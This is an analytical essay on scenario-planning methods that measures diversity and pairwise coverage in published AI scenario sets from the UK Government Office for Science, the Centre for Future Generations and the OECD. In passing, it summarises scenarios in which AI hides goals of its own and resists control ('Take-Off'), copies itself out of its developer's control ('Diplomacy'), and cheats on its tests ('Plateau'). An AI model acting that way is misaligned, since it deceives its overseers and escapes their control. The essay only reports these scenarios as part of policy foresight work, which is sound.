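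The AI licence shows why the combination is useful. Suppose it fails whenever the leading models are open, as they are in four of the eight scenarios (010, 011, 110 and 111). A planner looking only for failures might choose 110 and 111, which differ only in their safeguards. A planner looking only for diversity might choose 000 and 111, but the licence fails only in 111.

Doing both means choosing two failures that are as far apart as possible, such as 110 ("fast, open, weak") and 011 ("slow, open, strong"), the two scenarios suggested earlier for stress-testing the licence. The department would have to fix them differently. The first might call for controls on who can download a model. In the second, the licence is mostly a burden, which might call for a lighter licence.

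This approach needs a specific policy and a way to tell when it fails. The Ha Long scenarios had neither, because people in three countries were going to use them for different plans. A set containing only scenarios in which the policy fails is also one-sided, so planners may want to add one in which it works. In *Scenario search*, Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025) take a broader approach, using a computer to search for sets that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive.

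### The list of factors decides what counts as different

The main objection to distance measures is that the result depends on which factors somebody listed and how much weight each one has. In the AI example, scenario 000 differs from 100 only in the speed of progress, but from 011 in both openness and safeguards, so 011 is farther away. Suppose "progress in AI" is replaced with separate factors for progress in language, robotics and science, all of which are slow in 000 and 011 and fast in 100. Scenario 100 is then three steps from 000 and 011 is still two, so 100 is now farther away, although the futures are the same.

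Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki (2025), in *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, argue that dividing a factor into states can be fairly arbitrary. They also warn that the number of pairs to judge grows so quickly that planners may drop important factors to save work. In their alternative, each factor varies continuously, and experts estimate one correlation for each pair of factors. Ten factors then need 45 estimates, compared with 720 ratings in Seeve and Vilkkumaa's approach if each factor has four states. The method still requires someone to list the factors, and it assumes that they follow a bell curve and have straight-line relationships, which is a poor description of a sudden break such as a war.

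Lord and colleagues anticipated much of this objection. They designed their optimisation to be robust to uncertainty about how people frame the factors and states, and about what participants would consider diverse. Robust optimisation generally means looking for a choice that does well under many assumptions, even if it isn't the best under any one of them. The program also offers several diverse sets, so people can apply their own judgement.

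The cube example shows that this can work for weights. If the three factors have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, both sets have a total distance of 4(w₁ + w₂ + w₃), whatever the weights are. But the smallest distance in the first set is never below that in the second. With weights of 1, 1 and 1, the smallest distance is 2 in the first set and 1 in the second. With weights of 1, 1 and 3, it is 2 in both. A group that can't agree on the weights can therefore still agree that the first set is at least as good.

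Reweighting can't correct for a factor that isn't on the list. In Ha Long, conflict was not one of the four main factors, although it received ten votes for uncertainty, more than anything except markets. Land degradation received no uncertainty votes but became one of the four because so many people thought it relevant. Mason-D'Croz and colleagues attached all 30 remaining items, including conflict, to the main factors as sub-factors, and conflict does appear in the story of "Buffalo, Buffalo". But the writers added it after the selection, so it had no direct effect on which scenarios counted as diverse.

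There are still good reasons to measure. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* identifies two common faults in scenario sets used to guide decisions. Either every scenario stays close to business as usual, or the set mixes cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. Critics can also change a written list of factors and repeat the selection, as they can with a published cross-impact matrix. In Ha Long, adding peace or conflict as a fifth factor would have doubled the number of combinations to 72 before removing incompatible ones, which a computer could still handle easily. If the program had then chosen very different scenarios, the participants would have known that their set depended on leaving conflict out.

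## Measuring what the UK government's AI scenarios for 2030 cover

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) scores each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on every factor, so readers can check what the set leaves out. Few published scenario sets give enough detail for this. The office, which advises ministers on science, developed the scenarios in 2023 so that departments could test AI policies against them. In June 2026 it replaced them with a new set, which it also scored.

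### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed to the 2023 set. The office identified 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five factors: the capability of AI systems, access to them, their safety, how much people and businesses use them, and global cooperation. It then described two extreme but plausible states for each factor, which makes 2^5 = 32 combinations.

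To narrow these down, the office mapped how the factors affect each other and used morphological analysis, which removes every combination containing an impossible pair of states, as in the Ha Long exercise. Ritchey (2015) points out in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* that checking pairs is practical because their number grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. Nine factors with four states each make 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs of states. The UK office's five factors make 40 pairs of states, four for each of the ten pairs of factors.

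Excluding a few pairs can still remove many combinations, because each pair appears in eight of the 32. Suppose the five factors are listed in order and the analysts decide that no two adjacent factors can both be high. That excludes only four of the 40 pairs but leaves just 13 combinations. The office's shortlist also had 13 combinations. Its methodology chapter doesn't name the excluded pairs, so readers cannot check the judgements that removed the other 19.

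Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives three reasons for excluding a pair. Some pairs are contradictory in meaning. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, for instance, giving priority to the largest cities contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter. Other pairs, such as those involving a strategy of preventing earthquakes, conflict with what people know about the world. Others are possible but unacceptable to somebody. Ritchey warns analysts to use this last reason with care and to label it clearly. He also advises them to stay open to combinations that look strange at first.

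Analysts also risk excluding a pair because of an indirect link. Capable AI might displace workers mainly because firms use it more. If analysts exclude "high capability, low displacement", they also rule out the future in which AI is very capable but firms hardly use it. Ritchey recommends checking, for every two factors, whether one directly constrains the other.

Experts then voted on the 13 combinations, and the office chose five that it considered diverse and interesting. It gave them these scores, where 5 means the most capability, the most open access, and so on:

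| Factor | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The middle scores appear because the office added detail after the vote. It had also decided not to include any largely favourable scenario, because it wanted futures with problems for policymakers to solve.

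Experts had judged that low capability fits best with open access and weak safety, but the vote still produced "AI Disappoints", which combines low capability with restricted access and fairly good safety. This is a good sign for coverage, because a set made up only of the best-fitting pairs would leave out many surprises.

### The 2026 update

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has six factors with two extremes each, which make 64 combinations. Peer reviewers had objected that the factor "use" mixed up how widely people use AI with its effect on jobs, so the office made labour displacement a separate factor. It also renamed most of the other factors and rewrote the evidence and all the narratives.

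The office says it used the same methodology as before, but neither the methodology chapter nor Annex C, which compares the two sets, reports a new screening of the 64 combinations. Annex C matches four of the new scenarios to old ones and explains some of the changes to their scores. The office added the fifth, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
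|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that open models are about as good as closed ones. A high score for security means that AI does what its operators intend and that misuse is limited.

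In "Slow Burn", progress slows, and legal and social barriers limit what people let AI do. Progress is equally slow in "Open Frontier", but cheap open models spread widely and so does misuse. AI can do most remote work in both "Augmented Growth", where it mostly helps workers, and "Transformation Economy", where it replaces many of them and two US companies dominate the market. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly every cognitive task and hides goals of its own.

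These scores come from the headings in the narratives. The descriptions of the charts differ slightly, and Annex C gives "Slow Burn" a 2 for distribution instead of a 3.

### How far apart the scenarios are

The office did not measure how varied its set is, but anyone can do so from the scores. One way is to add up the differences between two scenarios' scores on all six factors. The total can range from 0 to 24.

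The most similar scenarios are "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", which differ by 8 points in total and by at most one point each on distribution, adoption, displacement and cooperation. For a ministry concerned only with jobs, the two would be much the same test. "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off" differ the most, by 17 points. The mean difference across all ten pairs is 11.6.

The highest possible mean for a set of five scenarios is 14.4, because even when two scenarios score 1 on a factor and the other three score 5, only six of the ten pairs differ on it. The UK set's mean is less than half of 24 but about 80% of this maximum, so by this measure the set is varied.

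### Which pairings the set contains

As with the distance measures in the previous section, a large total can hide a gap, so a second calculation checks for gaps directly. It counts scores of 1 and 2 as low, scores of 4 and 5 as high, and 3 as neither. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations (low-low, low-high, high-low and high-high), giving 60 combinations in all.

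Every factor is low in at least one scenario and high in at least one other, so the set passes the simpler test of including every state. But it contains only 34 of the 60 pairings. Most of the gaps arise because four states each appear in only one scenario:

| State | Only scenario that has it | What else is clearly low or high in that scenario |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | Take-Off | Low distribution, security and cooperation; high adoption and displacement |
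| High distribution | Open Frontier | Low capability, security and cooperation |
| Low adoption | Slow Burn | Low capability and displacement; high security |
| High cooperation | Augmented Growth | High security and adoption; low displacement |

Twenty of the 26 absent pairings involve at least one of these states. For example, a department planning for AI at the top of the capability scale has only "Take-Off", in which the AI is also dangerous. No scenario combines high capability with high security. "Augmented Growth" comes closest, with a security score of 5 and AI that matches the average person at most cognitive tasks.

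The set also has no scenario that combines high capability with high distribution. This is almost the same gap as in the small AI example at the start, where no scenario combined fast progress with open models. "Open Frontier" covers some of the same problems, though, because its open models can run cyberattacks lasting weeks.

The exact count depends on how one treats scores near the middle. If "Slow Burn" scores 2 for distribution, as in Annex C, the set contains 37 pairings. Even if every 3 counts as both low and high, three pairings are absent: high capability with low adoption, low security with high cooperation, and high displacement with high cooperation.

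The office concedes the first gap. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be used more, but it says organisational, legal and cultural barriers could prevent this. Its evidence makes a future with capable but little-used AI easy to believe. Only about one in four UK firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. The second gap is also hard to dismiss, because the office mentions that poor security could bring countries together.

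The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to test its own strategies. It assumed advanced AI and chose "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", which all score 4 or 5 on adoption. A health service might well face the future missing from the set, in which excellent AI exists but hospitals barely use it because of liability or old computer systems. The department may have added that future when it adapted the scenarios.

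Annex B of the update lists which states of the other factors are likely to accompany each factor. It names 22 different pairings (excluding an entry about constraints on capability), such as high capability with low security. The scenario set contains 19 of these, but only 15 of the other 38 pairings. It therefore mostly illustrates relationships that its writers already expected, which helps make each story believable but makes the set less useful for challenging those expectations.

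The scenarios leave out three expected pairings: low security with low adoption, low security with low displacement, and high distribution with high adoption. None is implausible enough to justify leaving it out. The first describes a simple future in which AI keeps going wrong and people avoid it.

### What the edits removed

The 2023 set included some of the missing futures, such as "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which combined very capable AI with open access and low use. The office merged it into another 2023 scenario, which became "Take-Off", because the two overlapped. Both raised concerns about AI that humans cannot control, but their scores differed by 11 points, the second-largest gap between any two scenarios in the 2023 set.

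The two sets share five factors, which make 40 pairings. The 2023 set contained 24 of them and the 2026 set contains 23. The new set gained seven pairings and lost eight, five of which had appeared only in the 2023 scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI".

The scenario set no longer combines high capability with high safety because two other scenarios changed. When "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became "Transformation Economy", its capability score fell from 4 to 3. "Take-Off" scores 1 for safety, down from its predecessor's 4, because the office wanted to bring out the theme of AI that resists control.

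Each change is reasonable for its scenario. The mean difference between scenarios on the five shared factors rose from 8.8 to 9.6, so someone who checked only whether the scenarios were distinct would have seen an improvement. If the office had checked the pairings after the edits, it would have seen which ones it was losing and could have decided whether to accept the loss.

That check would not take long. A full screening of the six factors needs 60 judgements, and only 20 involve the new factor. Publishing the judgements would also let readers calculate a fairer measure of coverage, the share of plausible pairings that the set contains. For instance, if experts ruled out ten of the 26 absent pairings, the set would contain 34 of the 50 plausible ones.

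### Six scenarios that contain every pairing

Covering all 60 pairings takes only six scenarios. In the first, every factor is low. Across the other five, each factor is high in three scenarios, and no two factors are high in the same three.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | low | low | low | low | low |
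| B | high | high | high | low | low | high |
| C | high | high | low | high | low | low |
| D | high | low | high | low | high | high |
| E | low | high | low | high | high | high |
| F | low | low | high | high | high | low |

The scenarios cover all four pairings of low and high for any two factors. Both factors are low in Scenario A. Each is high in three of the other five scenarios, and 3 + 3 is more than 5, so both must be high in at least one. Because they are not high in the same three, there is also a scenario in which only the first is high and another in which only the second is.

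There are ten ways to choose three scenarios out of five, so the same six scenarios could handle up to ten factors with two states each, even though ten such factors have 1,024 possible combinations.

Five scenarios can cover 57 of the 60 possible pairings of high and low scores for six factors. One scenario would set every factor low. Each factor would then be high in two of the other four scenarios, with no two factors high in the same two. The UK set covers 34 pairings, so its low coverage is not a result of having only five scenarios. The office used middle scores and chose combinations that made good stories.

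The office was probably right not to aim for all 60 pairings. Any set that covers them all must include low adoption with high labour displacement, as Scenario D does, but AI cannot replace large numbers of workers if few firms make much use of it. The office itself considers high adoption necessary for significant displacement. A policy team that finds one part of a scenario absurd may ignore the rest.

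Screening the pairings first and then covering only those that remain would avoid this problem. But a scenario can be hard to believe even if each of its pairs is acceptable. Six scenarios are also a lot for readers, given RIVM's warning about sets of more than four. Even if they covered every pair, they would miss some three-way combinations, because six factors have 160 three-way combinations of low and high, and six scenarios can contain at most 120 of them.

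A more modest step would be to add or replace one scenario. An extra scenario could add at most 11 new pairings to the UK set. One scenario that would add 11 has highly capable, widely available and dangerous AI in a cooperative world where few people rely on it, but it would be difficult to write convincingly.

A better candidate scenario starts from the gap the office acknowledged. In it, a few companies have very capable and well-controlled AI but restrict access to it. Laws and habits keep adoption low, few people lose their jobs, and countries do not cooperate. The scenario adds seven pairings, bringing the total to 41, and combines high capability with both high security and low adoption. The health department could use it immediately.

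### Ranges that go out of date

All these counts depend on what "low" and "high" mean, and the office changed that between the two sets.

| End of the scale | 2023 set | 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, low | AI improves gradually and is limited to "call and response" under human oversight | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones |
| Capability, high | The first artificial general intelligence (AGI), which acts without human input and improves itself | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
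| Use or adoption, low | AI plays a smaller part in daily life, and businesses develop few attractive products | People and businesses use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and with little autonomy |
| Cooperation, high | Countries share resources and align their rules, and there is less conflict | Rivalry and military use continue, but countries agree on shared standards |

The office points out that a capability score of 1 in the 2026 set still means AI substantially more capable than mid-2026 systems. In "Slow Burn", which scores 1, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. "AI Disappoints" also scored 1, but its AI struggled with multi-step tasks and usually needed close human oversight.

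AI capabilities passed the level described in that older scenario well before 2030. The office cites METR, an organisation that tests AI models and measures the length of software task they can complete about half the time. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The measure covers only software tasks, but it is enough to show that the old low end no longer described a possible 2030. A department still using the 2023 set in early 2026 therefore had only four plausible scenarios out of five.

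The pairing count would not have revealed this, because it treats a score of 1 as low whatever the 1 describes. A set can therefore keep the same measured coverage even after part of its range becomes impossible. Slow publication makes the problem worse. The office prepared the first set for a summit in November 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025.

Comparing scores from different years is also risky because the scales changed. Both publications define AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. In 2023, the top score required AGI that could also improve itself. In 2026, AI that matches the average person at most cognitive tasks scores only 3. The fall from 4 to 3 between "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Transformation Economy" therefore does not mean that the newer scenario has weaker AI. The change of scale also makes one of the gaps smaller than it looked,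 because the 2026 set does include fairly safe AI at about human level, though not safe AI that outperforms experts.

The cooperation scale, by contrast, became less demanding. "Augmented Growth" scores 5 although rivalry continues and some countries may be evading the shared standards. It would probably have scored lower on the 2023 scale, so part of the new set's gain in coverage comes from the change in definition.

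Scenario writers can check the low end of a capability scale by comparing it with systems already in use, perhaps once a year. In the 2026 set, the first assumption to check is that AI at the low end cannot drive scientific breakthroughs on its own.

The high end is harder to check because nobody can observe it yet. The 2023 set helped somewhat by listing "wildcards", radical outcomes the office considered possible but unlikely by 2030. One was an AI system that repeatedly improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all tasks. By 2026, self-improving AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had moved from the wildcards into one of the five main scenarios.

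## What screening removed from the Centre for Future Generations' AI scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also used morphological analysis for its AI scenarios, but unlike the UK office it published what it excluded. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting scenarios, written for policymakers, which start in 2025 and end by 2032.

### From 25 factors to ten endings

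The centre's staff started in August 2024 with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, although the published tables list only 22. To make the remaining factors as independent of each other as possible, they set aside causes that work mainly through other factors, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and consequences of other factors, such as job losses. That left nine, which they turned into yes-or-no questions.

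| Factor | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably does tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI could make AI research and development at least three times faster |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools are enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | Developers have a reliable way to make AI share their goals, even when people can no longer judge its work |
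| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10^27 calculations |
| Arms race | The US and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
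| International agreement | At least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced AI |

Nine yes-or-no questions give 2^9 = 512 possible combinations of answers. The Centre's staff removed those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into ten narratives. They drafted each narrative year by year and revised the drafts using comments from 20 outside experts.

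The final set has five scenarios with two endings each. Progress stalls in "Plateau", and a few American companies dominate in "Big AI". In "Diplomacy", an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control and the shock brings governments together. The US and China compete for military superiority in "Arms race", which ends either in war over Taiwan or in a tense balance between rival blocs. In "Take-off", AI automates its own development. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges the five scenarios only by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many control it.

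### Four rules and 210 combinations

The staff judged small groups of states instead of whole combinations and published four exclusions. The last column of this table classifies each exclusion by the reason the staff gave.

| What the staff removed | Their reason | Combinations affected | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, without an international agreement | The two cannot both be true while companies lead AI development | 64 | Contradiction |
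| An arms race without automated AI research | Governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority without rapid, research-driven gains | 128 | Implausibility |
| No scalable alignment and no automated AI research | Less capable AI makes misaligned goals a smaller worry | 128 | Irrelevance |
| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse matter more for policy, and the set had to stay small | 128 | Irrelevance |

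So only one of the four exclusions rests on a contradiction, and only one on implausibility.

The centre does not report how many combinations the rules left, but the number is easy to work out. The rules divide the factors into groups that do not affect one another:

- Automated research, alignment and the arms race form eight combinations. Four have automated research, and all of them survive. Of the four without it, only the one with alignment and no arms race does. That leaves five.
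- The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement form eight combinations, and one goes. That leaves seven.
- Open models and guardrails form four combinations, and one goes. That leaves three.
- No rule mentions useful agents, so both states remain.

The rules removed 302 combinations, or 59%, leaving 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. The staff then used grouping and judgement to turn these into ten narratives, an average of 21 combinations each, which was a larger proportional reduction than the rules made.

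The centre grouped combinations by asking whether changing one factor would alter what a scenario meant for decisions. For example, it asked whether open models or better alignment would make much difference to a story about escalation between the US and China. If not, it did not write a separate scenario. This is a sensible test, though the centre acknowledges that the grouping lost some nuance. Readers can check the first cut but not this larger one, because the centre published no list of which combinations went into which narrative.

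The rules also raised the share of combinations in which AI research is automated, from half of the original 512 to 80% (168) of the remaining 210, because two of the rules apply only to futures without automated research. In the other 42, developers have solved scalable alignment and there is no arms race, which is a strange picture of slow progress. If alignment hardly matters in such futures, the staff could have ignored that factor there, but they removed every one in which alignment is unsolved. "Plateau" does not fit this pattern, because its developers never automate research and they struggle with AI systems that cheat on their tests.

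The rules also kept some doubtful combinations. In 84 of the 210, AI can triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably do routine office tasks. This is at least as hard to believe as an arms race without automated research, though it isn't a contradiction, since AI might be much better at writing code than at dealing with customers.

The centre's own "Arms race" scenario casts doubt on that last exclusion. In the story, the US president starts a secret project with AI companies in 2026, after a model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and China soon follows. The story doesn't describe AI agents dramatically speeding up research until late 2027. The scenario fits the rule because automated research does arrive, but its governments started racing over hacking and military uses. If they can start for that reason, they could also keep racing if research automation never came.

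### Two apparent slips

The rule meant to exclude futures with powerful open models but no misuse seems to be coded wrongly. The centre writes it as powerful open models = 1 and guardrails against misuse = 0, but in its table 0 means that guardrails are not good enough. Taken literally, the rule removes the futures with misuse that the staff wanted to keep.

Either way, 210 combinations remain, and 70 of them have powerful open models. The guardrails are adequate in all 70 with the printed code and inadequate in all 70 with the code reversed. The staff appear to have worked with the reversed version, since in "Decentralised mayhem", one ending of "Plateau", users strip the safeguards from an open model and set off a wave of cyberattacks. Another problem is that the guardrails factor covers closed models and biological design tools, so neither code records whether people misuse open models.

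The other slip concerns the US lead. The table defines a narrow lead as less than a year, but the explanation of the rule defines it as at least a year. The rule makes sense only with the table's definition, because if an American company is a year ahead of everyone, its lead over China cannot be less than a year. With the other definition, there would be no conflict, and the rule would remove the ordinary future in which an American company is far ahead and no treaty exists.

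Even the table's definition does not produce a complete contradiction. If a Chinese company were the front-runner, the leading American developer would be behind and would therefore count as less than a year ahead. The rule therefore also removes every future in which a Chinese company leads by more than a year without an international agreement. Such a future may be unlikely, but a European government choosing its suppliers might well want to consider it.

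### A future removed although nobody called it unlikely

The centre says it left out powerful open models without large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios, "not because [this combination] is unlikely". The second reason is weak, since the staff aimed for no more than ten narratives regardless of how many combinations survived screening.

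The first reason works for a government that wants to know what could go wrong with open models. But a government deciding whether to restrict them also needs to know what it would lose, and a scenario set in which open models always lead to disaster would make a restriction look better than it is. Many European officials hope for the future the rule removed, because open models would let public services use AI without depending on American companies.

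Something close to it reappeared when the staff wrote the stories. In "The agent economy", an ending of "Big AI", open models only slightly worse than the best American ones give users an alternative, and no large-scale misuse follows. The finished set therefore excludes less than the rule suggests, but someone who used the 210 combinations directly, for instance to pick a diverse set by computer, would still miss this possibility.

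### Why planners screen for plausibility

Screening for plausibility keeps out scenarios that would use up attention and one of the four or five places in a set. Participants who find one scenario silly may also stop taking the others seriously. At scenario workshops for a British defence company, employees sometimes proposed meteor strikes or alien invasions. Wright and Goodwin (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, explain that the usual scenario method has no place for such events because it builds stories from causes that people can trace back to the present. Goodwin and Wright (2010), in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, give 3,000% economic growth as another example of an outcome that nobody could explain.

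The opposite view is that screening protects what people already believe and removes the surprises that scenarios are supposed to prepare them for. The Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies quotes its director, Jim Dator: "Any useful statement about the futures should appear to be ridiculous." Dator reasons that new technologies make new behaviour and values possible, and that these look absurd until people get used to them. The Voroscope's *On examining Preposterous! futures* (2015) draws partly on this remark to argue for a separate category of "preposterous" futures, those that people judge impossible or expect never to happen. It calls this category perhaps the most important.

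Dator's remark is easy to misuse. Even if every useful idea about the future sounds ridiculous, most ridiculous ideas may still be useless, and the remark offers no way to tell which are which. It does suggest that seeming absurd is a poor reason to remove a scenario. A better reason is that nobody can describe how the scenario would come about, which is the test Wright and Goodwin use.

Recent progress in AI shows that a cautious screen can remove scenarios that turn out to be right. By METR's figures, the length of software tasks AI could manage rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. A planner in 2023 who thought a doubling every year was generous would have expected tasks of roughly 15 minutes by February 2026, and would probably have rejected a scenario with 12-hour tasks. The same planner would also have rejected many wild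 predictions that never came true. Nobody has counted those, so one correct prediction does not show that the screen was bad overall.

Wright and Goodwin argue that scenario planning can strengthen a group's existing view. People who imagine a chain of events in detail tend to come to see it as more likely. If they built the chain from their current assumptions, they become more confident in those assumptions. They also tend to pick familiar uncertainties, such as exchange rates, or ones in the news.

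Goodwin and Wright describe a workshop at a European bank's mortgage business, held only months before the American sub-prime crisis, when risky home loans failed on a large scale. The directors built their scenarios around borrowers who might be unable to repay interest-only mortgages and around the future of mortgage brokers. They showed no awareness of what could cause the crisis, and the bank was considering lending more to sub-prime borrowers. Screening did not cause this failure, because nobody seems to have proposed a sub-prime collapse in the first place. Looser screening rules would not have helped the bank unless someone had raised the idea.

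### When "plausible" means "probable"

Derbyshire's experiment gives the critics better support. It tested many scenario planners' assumption that people think more broadly when they consider what is plausible instead of what is probable.

The 264 participants, all with degrees or equivalent qualifications, looked at diagrams of what drives COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the UK. They saw the current figures and gave a high and a low value for a date six months or a year ahead. One group gave "probable" values, another "plausible" values and the third "surprising" values.

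For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was about £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was small but statistically significant. For COVID-19 deaths, that difference was not significant, and "surprising" again gave the widest gap. The COVID-19 result for "surprising" is less secure because it came entirely from participants who saw a simpler diagram, and a few very large answers in that group seem to have raised the average.

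If workshop participants understand "plausible" and "probable" as the participants in Derbyshire's experiment did, a group that sets out to remove implausible scenarios may be removing improbable ones. Ramírez and Selin had questioned the sharp line between plausibility and probability after tracing the history of both words, but they offered their conclusions only as tentative propositions. Derbyshire's participants came from an online recruitment site and were not experts, and the experiment did not ask them to accept or reject scenarios. It also did not test whether the wider ranges were more useful, and anyone can widen a range by naming absurd numbers.

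### What planners could do instead

The simplest remedy is to remove only contradictions, much as the participants in Ha Long did when they screened. For the centre's scenarios, this would mean keeping only the rule about the front-runner, which leaves 448 combinations. Half of them would have automated research, as in the original 512. The staff could still group the combinations, or a program could pick a few that differ widely, so nobody would have to write 448 stories.

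Some odd combinations would get through, and the planners would have to drop them later. But they would then be judging a few scenarios one at a time, and could look for a story that made sense of each. A rule about a pair of factors removes 128 combinations at once, before anyone has looked for such a story. The argument for this remedy is good, but no study here compares a scenario set made this way with one from a stricter screen.

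Planners can also keep a reserve list of what they rejected. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) argues for planning with unlikely, high-impact events because trends have become less reliable signs of disruption. Wright and Goodwin propose a separate list for shocks that would not fit into a causal story, such as natural disasters or malicious rumours. A team could identify these by brainstorming or by playing an adversary trying to harm the organisation. But Wright and Goodwin also suggest filtering the list by likelihood and impact, which could bring back the screening it was meant to correct.

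The most encouraging example is the UK office's wildcard about self-improving AI, which later became part of a main scenario. A reserve list can keep an idea available until it looks more plausible, although the office might have added this one in 2026 anyway. The centre could list its four rules with a note on what would make it reconsider each one, since a list of all 302 rejected combinations would be useless to most readers. For instance, it might restore the combination of an arms race and no automated research if both governments launched huge projects while AI still contributed little to research.

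A more demanding remedy is to work backwards from extreme outcomes. In Wright and Goodwin's version, an organisation lists its main objectives and estimates the best and worst results it could get on each. It then makes those results more extreme and asks whether any circumstances could cause them. If it finds some, it pushes the results further and asks again, and if not, it has to write down why. The organisation still uses plausibility to decide where to stop, but only after it has looked for circumstances that could produce the result.

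Applied to the centre's missing future, this approach would start from an extreme success in which anyone can download very capable AI and no large-scale misuse follows. Participants would then ask what must have happened to make that possible. Developers might have found safeguards that users could not remove, unlike those in "Decentralised mayhem", which hold for only a few months. Or companies and governments might have strengthened their computer security first. Either answer would give a policymaker something to work on, so the combination was not irrelevant.

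Some evidence supports this remedy. Wright and Goodwin cite a 1989 experiment in which people thought of more causes for an event when they imagined it had already happened. Derbyshire's results also suggest that asking directly for surprising values makes people consider more extreme ones. But more causes and wider ranges are only inputs to scenarios, and Goodwin and Wright concede that even a wider set may miss the rare event that occurs.

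Planners could also have outsiders challenge each exclusion. Scenario planners already invite "remarkable people", who hold unusual views, to their workshops. Goodwin and Wright say it is unknown whether such people would have put the sub-prime crisis on the bank's agenda. They review better evidence from research on group decisions:

- In one study, groups that argued opposing positions or appointed a devil's advocate rated their recommendations and their questioning of assumptions more highly than groups that sought consensus. These were the participants' own opinions of their work.
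- Another study found that people who really disagree prompt a wider search for information than people playing the part, though the group tends to dislike them.
- In a laboratory experiment, the wording of a problem swayed groups less if their members had started from different perspectives.

The staff had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but the centre's own experts persuaded them to add the ending with a lasting balance between rival blocs. However, the experts commented on drafts of the stories after the staff had removed combinations, and the centre does not report asking them to review the four rules. The centre chose experts without direct ties to the AI industry to keep the work independent of commercial interests. This may have excluded some people with useful objections.

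None of this research measured whether a remedy leads to better plans, and there was little evidence on scenario planning in general when these proposals appeared. Phadnis (2017) found only three earlier experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgement. All three used students, and the two that looked at confidence reached opposite conclusions. Goodwin and Wright knew of one study on company performance, with replies from 22 water companies and 25 IT consultancies. They thought this was too few to draw even tentative conclusions.

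With so little evidence about benefits, it is reasonable to choose the method that takes less time. Working backwards requires its own workshop, while an outside reviewer might need only an afternoon to challenge four written rules. A reviewer who compared the centre's rules with its table of definitions would probably have found both slips, and could have asked why the centre removed a future that nobody thought unlikely.

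## Best, worst and middle cases in the OECD's AI scenarios

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises its members on policy. Their scenarios vary only in how fast AI improves, whereas the UK government and the Centre for Future Generations combined several factors in each of theirs. The paper describes four classes of scenario, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates, and concludes that all four are plausible.

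A set like this is easy to explain, but readers can also easily turn it back into a single forecast.

### Four speeds of progress

Hobbs and colleagues rate the AI of 2030 on nine abilities, from language and creativity to handling physical objects. Level 5 is roughly human level, and the AI of late 2024 was at level 2 or 3 on each. They also project METR's figures for the longest software tasks AI can manage, measured by how long a human expert would need. The last column of this table adds up the nine scores. This total is crude because a step on one scale may not equal a step on another.

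| Class | AI in 2030 | Longest software tasks | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much like the AI of 2025; people still have to prompt and check it carefully | 4 hours | 22 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined computer tasks | 2 days | 26 |
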